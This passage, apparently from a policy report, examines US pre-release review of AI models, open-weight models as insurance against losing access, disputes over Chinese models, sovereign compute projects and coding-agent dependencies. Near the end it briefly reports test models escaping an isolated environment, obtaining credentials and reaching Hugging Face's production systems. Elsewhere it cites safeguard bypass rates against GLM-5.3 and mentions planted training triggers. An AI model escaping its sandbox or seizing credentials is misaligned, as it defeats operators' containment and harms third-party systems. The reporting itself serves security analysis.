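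The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), similarly describes the executive order as creating an involuntary approval regime in practice. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI's main competitor had also just lost its best product.

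The process is still formally voluntary. No law requires a developer to show a model to the government before release, and OpenAI agreed to the delay. The executive order's clause on licensing says only that its own section does not authorise mandatory licensing, and another section preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The department could therefore use export law without breaching the order, although the Center for American Progress sees the June letter as a "stark contradiction" of the clause. A company that declines to take part in the voluntary framework risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's, so participation may be close to mandatory in practice.

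The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read it while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under freedom-of-information law and then sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, internal deliberations and material protected by other laws.

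Classified tests of hacking ability are easy to justify, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the steps a developer must follow or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A French hospital, for example, cannot find out whether foreign organisations are eligible for early access. The independence of the testing is also in question. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

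The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that BIS could make itself by publishing a control that states the technical characteristics of the models it covers. Neither proposal would guarantee foreign customers access, but published criteria would give them a better idea of which models they might lose.

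## The case for open weights as insurance against withdrawal

Customers can protect themselves against losing access to a model by downloading an open-weight one, because nobody can remotely disable a copy on their own disks. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, concludes that open weights suit a government that wants control, since it can keep using a model whatever happens to the vendor's policies or finances.

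Suppose the imaginary health ministry ran such a model on its own machines to summarise doctors' letters. An order like the one in June would not interrupt the work, and no letter would leave the building. The ministry would also avoid the ordinary commercial risk that the vendor of a closed model changes or retires it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recognises these benefits, along with lower costs and the freedom to adapt a model.

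Supporters also value being able to inspect the weights, but this helps less than it does with ordinary software. The ministry's staff can test the model as often as they like and confirm that it has not changed since the last test. These tests are useful, but they don't show what the model will do in situations nobody tested. The staff also cannot read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, makes this point against people who compare open weights to open-source software.

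### How good the replacement would be

The value of this insurance depends on what the replacement can do when a closed model is withdrawn. The most detailed official evidence concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released as a remote service on 16 July 2026, promising the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested the model's ability to carry out attacks, but the results also matter to defenders, who need many of the same skills to find flaws before attackers do.

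In the first test, Kimi K3 had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever taking full control of the target program. The previous best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24%.

The second test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

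The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the 41 browser tasks. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The closed models also ran without the safeguards that a hospital's security team would normally face. Those safeguards may block the same work, which would make the practical gap for that team smaller than the scores suggest.

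*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time. For each open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. A downloaded model does not improve by itself, so its owner falls a day further behind each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

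The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, in June. A customer who lost access to Fable and refused to use Chinese models would therefore have waited almost six months for an open-weight model of equal general ability.

The gap is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, Barry estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A later test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has roughly held. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's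 weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private figure is probably a better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's unpublished documents. Raschka's estimate of three months looks optimistic, and none of these figures fits Grogan's claim in March that open models had already reached frontier performance. A delay of eight months hardly matters for summarising letters, but it could matter a great deal to a team trying to find flaws before attackers with the newest models do.

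### Hubs, licences, chips and the next release

The ministry will probably get the weights from Hugging Face, an American company that might have to remove Moonshot's models if the US Treasury sanctioned Moonshot. The ministry could then turn to ModelScope, but it would be safer to make its own copy beforehand. It should also record the file's digital fingerprint so that it can check any later copy for changes, since hubs sometimes carry faulty or malicious files. The copy would be cheap to store. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes four bits, the model takes about 1.4 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

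The ministry can legally use the weights it has downloaded only if their licence allows it. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. The licence for its earlier Kimi K2 was fairly generous and only required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, does not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to run the models, even if they have downloaded them. By contrast, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

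Running the model costs far more than storing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This reduces the computation, but the machines must still hold all the parameters in memory, because different tokens use different ones. At four bits each, the weights would just about fill ten Nvidia H200 chips. In practice the ministry would need at least two servers with eight chips each, and more if thousands of doctors used the service at once. It would have to own these machines or reserve them in advance, because after a sudden withdrawal other customers would be looking for chips too.

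Needing chips also brings back the dependence on Washington. A supplier can sell H200s to a German ministry without a US licence, but under the November rule it needs one to sell them to a Brazilian ministry, even if that ministry only wants to run a model it has already downloaded. The Brazilian ministry might settle for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

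This insurance also has to be renewed with newer weights, and the developer decides when to release them and what they can do. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own paid service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It kept the promise, but for those twelve days customers depended on Moonshot just as they would on the developer of a closed model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attack code before releasing the weights. This was a sensible precaution, but a security team planning to rely on the open version may get a weaker tool than the developer could have given it.

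### The American dispute over Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this insurance also depends on whether the United States lets its companies use, host and improve them. Kimi K3 made that uncertain. According to 虎嗅网, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers around 21 July of stealing American developers' work. He threatened sanctions and export restrictions, and said American companies might have to disclose their use of Chinese models.

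On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) reported that researchers quickly questioned the charge. Fable had been available for three days in June and returned to the public on 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, said nobody could train a model of that quality so quickly by distillation alone. The timing makes it implausible that Fable explains most of Kimi K3's ability, but Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short.

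Nearly 200 start-ups and other organisations wrote to President Trump the same day through a new group called the Little Tech Association. They opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, arguing that it would not stop those models from spreading elsewhere. The signatories named in Constantin (2026), *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, include Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Proton, a privacy company. Suhail Doshi, who founded an AI infrastructure company, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of firms out of business by forcing them to buy expensive closed models. Harry Godfrey, the association's director, asked for targeted safeguards. Both the start-ups and the closed-model companies that would gain their business have a financial interest in the decision.

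Larger companies followed on 24 July with a statement called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft hosts on its website. China's state news agency, Xinhua, counted 32 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, GitHub and Hugging Face, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and reduce dependence on a single provider, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also accepted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked for legal action against unlawful distillation, without broad limits on what is a common technique. 虎嗅网 points out that the statement never mentions China, and criticises it for leaving the limits of lawful distillation undefined.

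*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter's first 25 signatories. OpenAI then signed, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* also reported. This was a change of direction for OpenAI, which in March 2025 had proposed to the White House that America's closest allies ban Chinese models that endanger privacy or security.

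Anthropic has argued the other side in more detail. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the company's simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it accepts that defenders benefit too. The company sells a competing product, so its tests deserve some caution, but AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These results support stronger safeguards before release, but they do less to justify banning American companies from using a model that attackers everywhere have already downloaded.

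The supporters of open weights seem to have held off a ban so far. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the Microsoft statement, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The article, published on 29 October, still describes restrictions as something the coalition hopes to avoid. But carrying out Bessent's threats would not require a new law, because the Treasury and Commerce Departments can already sanction or list individual companies. A European customer could keep any weights it had downloaded, but American clouds and hubs might stop supporting them.

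### China's control over the next model

China's security assessment and registration rules apply to public AI services, so they do not seem to cover merely posting weights for foreigners to download. Beijing could still restrict such releases under its export law. Its list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, when an update gave the government a say over any foreign sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent company with Chinese founders, complied with the export rules.

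Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They conclude that the open-weight hedge is "more capable and more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". Such an attack is plausible because hackers anywhere can use a Chinese model's open weights against Chinese targets. For now, though, Chinese officials have reasons to like the publicity that open models bring. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, presents the Little Tech letter as a global "vote of confidence" in China's open-source AI.

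Companies may also hold weights back for commercial reasons. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, for its paid service. A developer that releases weights to attract users has less reason to continue once it has those users.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government could by itself remove a popular model from both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Users in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face without workarounds since 2023, so they rely on unofficial mirrors or ModelScope. Chinese developers still upload their models to Hugging Face for users elsewhere. Beijing could much more easily prevent the release of the next Chinese model, because it would only have to instruct the developer.

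This makes dependence on Chinese open weights different from dependence on an American closed model. In June, Fable's users lost access to the model within hours. If Beijing stopped new releases, the health ministry could keep summarising letters with Kimi K3.1 Pro for years while the model slowly became outdated. As insurance, the weights would give it time to find another supplier. A security team would have much less time, because its opponents would keep getting better models.

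### Safeguards, political slant and training data

The most serious objection to open weights is that anyone can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. The Decoder reports that AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Supporters reply that defenders can use the same models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

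Both sides are partly right, because publishing weights and using them are different decisions. When a developer publishes a model, it exposes hospitals and companies around the world to better-equipped attackers. A ministry that downloads the model afterwards adds almost nothing to that danger. It can reasonably use Kimi K3 and still support rules that would have made Moonshot test and protect the model better before release. Funding or encouraging new releases as insurance for itself is harder to defend, since other people would bear much of the risk.

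Political slant is a smaller concern for most uses but a real one for a public body. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Users can partly correct this by retraining the model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress, and published the result. The same openness also lets others remove safeguards. Retraining fixes only the slant that someone has thought to look for, so a ministry drafting information about Taiwan should test the model on that subject in the ministry's own language. The risk is much lower for summaries of blood tests.

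Undisclosed training data causes a problem that testing cannot fully solve. If Moonshot does not publish its training data, a customer cannot check whether it included copyrighted books, private records or examples planted to trigger bad behaviour, and cannot rebuild the model without them. Some researchers therefore think open weights are not enough for sovereignty. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if others can derive its weights from public data by following public steps. It represents training as a chain from raw text through each computation to the finished weights. One secret dataset or missing recipe in that chain disqualifies the model, so training a Chinese model's weights further on public data would not make it sovereign.

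Their own model, a reranker that sorts search results by relevance, meets this test. Most of the experiments used no more than a handful of graphics processors, and Lin and colleagues found the model competitive with rerankers built on other companies' open weights. This shows that a university can build a useful component independently, but it is little evidence that Claude could be replaced the same way. Lin and colleagues do not claim that it could, and they expect early systems to combine their components with closed models. They also accept standard public datasets as starting points, including one that Microsoft compiled. Their definition therefore measures whether others can reproduce a model, not whether every part of it came from the home country.

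Their standard is stricter than protection against sudden withdrawal requires. The health ministry can keep using Kimi K3 without knowing how Moonshot trained it. Full openness becomes valuable when the ministry has to explain where the data came from, or when a developer stops releasing models and others want to continue its work, though they would still need enough computing power to repeat the training. Public institutions can produce a fully open model, as two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre did in 2025 when they released Apertus with its data sources, code and weights. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth of Kimi K3's total, and its developers trained it in Switzerland on Nvidia chips.

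## The case for negotiated access and shared capacity

Switzerland's Apertus is much weaker than the best American and Chinese models, and advocates of negotiated access expect the same of most national efforts. They argue that no country outside the United States and China can keep pace at the frontier, so the others should bargain for secure access to foreign models, run models for essential services on domestic machines, and pool their money for whatever one country cannot afford alone. Woodward and Rogoyski make this case in the most detail.

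### The cost of keeping up

The cost of training frontier AI models grew two- to threefold a year for eight years, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which predicted that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that the cost is growing 3.5-fold a year. Developers have increased the computing power they use about fivefold a year since 2020, and chips have become cheaper much too slowly to offset this. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a government that matched a $1 billion training run this year would need $3.5 billion next year and about $12 billion the year after.

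The machines cost far more than any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that a data centre with one gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In a later model, Epoch AI estimated that owning and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years.

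The 90% figure for the two producer states' share of computing power dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. A newer, lower estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, suggests that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Both estimates are based on where the chips are, which understates American control because American cloud companies also own data centres abroad. Five of these companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

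China's record complicates the argument. Its developers have roughly a tenth of the world's supply, yet Raschka estimates that they have come within about three months of the best closed models. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. Skilled researchers evidently matter a lot, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that money alone does not buy their know-how. Still, China's tenth is more than half of what all countries outside the two producers have combined. The figures show that a single middle power would struggle to keep up, but not that a large, well-run coalition would fail.

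Matching last year's models is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

### What national projects have built

Many governments are trying to build their own capacity anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these efforts in its Sovereign AI Index. The index includes projects that a government ties to national strategy and that put substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data. As of June 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 184 projects, of which 59% concerned infrastructure such as data centres, 32% models and 9% data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the projects are spread over 67 countries, 40% of which back only one project.

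The money is much more concentrated. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. These totals mix announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent, so they don't show how much anyone has built.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, but some governments may not have named their suppliers.

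About 40% of the model projects now train a model from scratch, which CNAS attributes to fear of losing foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. One of the more ambitious is A.X K1, which a South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. It has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for each token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens of text took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as estimated by a standard rule of thumb. That is a fiftieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model.

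A weaker model may still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Training, inference and the layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control of training from control of inference. A state that controls training can make a new model when it needs one. With control of inference alone, the state runs a model that someone else made, but it chooses the machines and the law that applies to them. It can protect users' data and keep the service running, but it inherits the model's abilities and faults. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think that inference accounts for most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure, while most announced investment goes into training.

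They estimate the cost of four layers that a state without frontier developers could afford:

| Layer | What the government pays for | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and governance | Control of training and user data, and legal powers to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
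| National models | Adapting open-weight models to national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also recommend access guarantees, shared regional capacity and better basic cybersecurity, but they put no price on these.

The estimate for inference looks plausible for a government's own needs. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost $2–3 million. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and servers on that scale would cost about $220 million at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. But these sums would not buy enough capacity for a whole economy. If a country's businesses used AI heavily,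 most of their requests would probably still go to foreign companies.

For continuity, Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and practise switching to it. This is sensible, but many European ministries would refuse to send confidential work to a Chinese company's service. Their two suppliers would then both be American and subject to the same export law.

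### A planner's model of interdependence

A government also has to decide how to divide its budget between these layers and how much to rely on foreign partners. Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting firm Accenture, treat this as an optimisation problem. Their model scores four pillars from 0 to 1: data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M), and normative alignment (N), or how well AI reflects local languages and values. Spending x on data, for example, produces a score of 1 − e<sup>−ax</sup>, where a measures how efficiently the country turns money into capacity. The score rises quickly at first, then more slowly as spending increases.

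Control over models also depends on the product of the data and computing scores. A country with excellent data and no chips gets nothing from this term, so Singh and Sengupta recommend investing in both together. Their sovereignty index, S, is a weighted sum of the four scores:

S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N

The government chooses the weights, which add up to 1. It then divides its budget so that the last rupee spent on each pillar raises S by the same amount. A programme is worth funding only if its return per rupee is at least μ/α, where μ is the cost to society of raising a rupee of public money and α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty rather than openness.

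For India, Singh and Sengupta take μ from a 1987 study that put it between 1.54 and 2.17. Dividing μ by α, which they set at 0.7, gives a minimum return of 2.2 to 3.1. They conclude that India should not expand programmes that leave chips idle or datasets unused, and should prefer models adapted to health or agriculture over a single frontier model.

These recommendations are sensible, but the calculation adds little to them. The study measured μ in money, whereas S is a score between 0 and 1, so nobody can tell whether a new supercomputer passes the test without first deciding how many rupees a given increase in S is worth.

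The model also gives a formula for the best level of openness, on a scale from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in international networks). The formula is (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, where g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the harm from exposure to foreign partners and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. If α is 0.7, g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 0.4, the best level is 0.5. If a shutdown like the one in June led the government to double its estimate of p, the best level would fall to 0.125. These values are invented, but they show how strongly the recommended level depends on trust in the supplier, which the model takes as given.

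### The EU's gigafactories

Europe's largest plan for pooling capacity is its AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, invited bids to build up to seven of them. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The budget is about €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. The public money would buy computing time, so operators would already have a large customer when they raised private capital, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

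Much of this money is uncertain. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at only about €1 billion, with a similar amount due from member states. Further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Bidding has also been delayed. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but the deadline for one of the two lots is now 4 February 2027 because governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The other lot closed on 3 December. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months.

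At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 600,000 chips in total. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single data centre in Tennessee, has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would use up the entire gigafactory budget in less than a year. The plan is therefore too small to put seven separate consortia at the frontier. It would still greatly help with running models and training medium-sized ones, since Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

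The chips will be mostly American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. Those companies could not deliver it if the US government refused them an export licence.

### What the middle powers can offer or withhold

The most obvious leverage is in chipmaking. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But withholding lithography machines would work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running, and it would hurt friendly countries, because the shortage would appear first at factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The US government can also restrict ASML's exports because the machines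 contain American technology, and Taiwan depends on American military support.

Foreign customers provide a growing share of American developers' revenue, which makes a long ban expensive. This may have helped to shorten the June order but did not prevent it.

AI Frontiers describes data centre sites as more promising, because American developers are short of computing power. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029 for capacity in a competitor's cluster. If such companies relied on European data centres, the US government would damage its own industry by provoking Europe. Europe would first have to speed up planning decisions and lower industrial electricity prices, which are roughly double US prices. It would also have to accept more American computing on its territory, which is hard to reconcile with CADA's aim of strengthening European providers.

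Britain's skill in testing models gives American developers a reason to share them early, but it did not win Britain an exemption from the June order.

These strengths belong to different countries, so combining them takes coordination. AI Frontiers suggests joint purchasing modeled on the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European governments developed together. But it concedes that middle powers have few existing channels for coordinating on AI.

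The UAE has gone furthest in bargaining on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Singh and Sengupta note that Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024 came with an assurance agreement between the two governments and commitments on AI safety and security. The UAE had unusual means to bargain with, having reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Despite these agreements and this spending, Fable stopped running in Abu Dhabi in June.

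### Whether a promise of access can be believed

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. A contract with Anthropic cannot guarantee them, because the company has to obey the US government whatever it has promised its customers. Only the US government could make that commitment, and a new president could abandon it. Allies have little reason to trust such a commitment after Washington's reversals over the Diffusion Rule and the June order.

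Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski infer that allies never fully believe assurances of continued access. They expect the problem to be worse for AI, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

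The comparison has limits. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, so Europe had to catch up only once, whereas a copy of today's best model would be outdated within months. Galileo, which the European Commission proposed in 1999, also did not offer its first services until December 2016. Europeans relied on GPS in the meantime, and the United States did not cut them off.

Galileo also improved Europe's bargaining position long before it worked. The United States had opposed the project, but in 2004, before Europe had launched any Galileo satellites, the United States signed an agreement to make GPS and Galileo compatible. The gigafactories could have a similar effect without matching Colossus 2, if Washington believes Europe will finish them. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most people hardly noticed because their phones also used GPS. That supports Woodward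 and Rogoyski's advice to have more than one supplier.

The US government could agree in advance on a list of allied cybersecurity agencies and hospitals that would keep access to a model during a restriction. This would be more credible than a guarantee never to withdraw the model, which officials would probably break if they thought the model was dangerous. The government improvised a similar arrangement for American organisations when it partly restored access to Mythos.

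The United States has its own reason to offer such terms. CNAS argues that fear of losing access is driving the growth of sovereign AI projects, and urges Washington to make access more predictable. It could do so through the American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026. Groups of American companies can compete in the program for federal support to sell complete packages of AI technology to foreign partners (CNAS, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski want such packages to include enforceable guarantees of continued service.

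## Does a change of host remove foreign control?

A government that doubts American promises of access can move its systems to hosts that the US government cannot command. This ends foreign control only over the parts that move. A coding agent is a demanding test of how much the move achieves, because it depends on every layer from the code-hosting platform down to the chips.

### The parts of a coding agent

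Suppose a programmer in a European transport ministry asks an agent to fix a fault in the software that calculates road tolls. The control program copies the code from its repository on the forge into an isolated workspace on a computer, where mistakes do little damage. It then sends the request and some of the files to the model service. The model replies with an instruction, such as opening another file or running a command. The control program carries out the instruction and sends back the result. They repeat this until the model proposes a finished change.

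The agent downloads components from a package registry. It uses login credentials to look up bug reports and internal documents through tool connections. Machines called test runners run automated tests on the proposed change before a programmer reviews it. Everything runs on servers in a cloud or in the ministry's own data centre, and the model also needs advanced chips.

The company that runs the model therefore sees much of the code without hosting the repository. However, the ministry can host the workspace and the credentials itself, whoever made the model, and these limit the damage an agent can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment, obtained credentials and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the poor isolation rather than any intent in the models, and argue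 that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. Hosting the workspace and credentials itself gives the ministry real control, but its own staff must then isolate the agent properly.

### Three setups and four shocks

In the first setup, the ministry buys everything from American companies. GitHub stores the code and runs the tests, and a closed American model runs in an American company's data centre in Frankfurt.

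In the second case, the ministry runs its own forge, as the Dutch government does. It also hosts the test runners and workspace and holds the credentials. It uses an open-source control program but still sends requests to the American model.

The third setup replaces that model with a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on machines that a European-owned company operates. All three setups use American-designed chips and download components from npm and PyPI.

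The table gives the likely result of each of four shocks. These results are based on the law and past cases, because no ministry is known to have been through all four.

| Shock | All US services | European forge, US model | European forge, open model on European machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US demand for data | US companies may have to hand over code, test records and requests to the model | The forge is out of reach, but the model company may have to hand over files the agent sent | No US company holds the data, but a host with US business may still receive an order |
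| Export order against the model | The agent stops until the ministry changes model; the forge keeps working | The same | The agent keeps working |
| US sanctions on the ministry | Forge, model and cloud stop, and private code may be locked in | The model stops; the forge keeps working without new components from US registries | Forge and model keep working, but European banks and hosts may withdraw |
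| Vendor outage | A GitHub or model failure stops the agent; a GitHub failure also stops the tests | A failure of the ministry's forge or of the model service stops the agent | No outside model service can fail, but the ministry and its host must repair everything |

### Data demands and the French Senate hearing

In the second setup, the European forge protects the code less than it seems to, because the agent keeps sending files to an American company. If a contract required the company to delete each request after answering it, investigators would have less to demand. Such a contract may not help against a surveillance order that covers future traffic.

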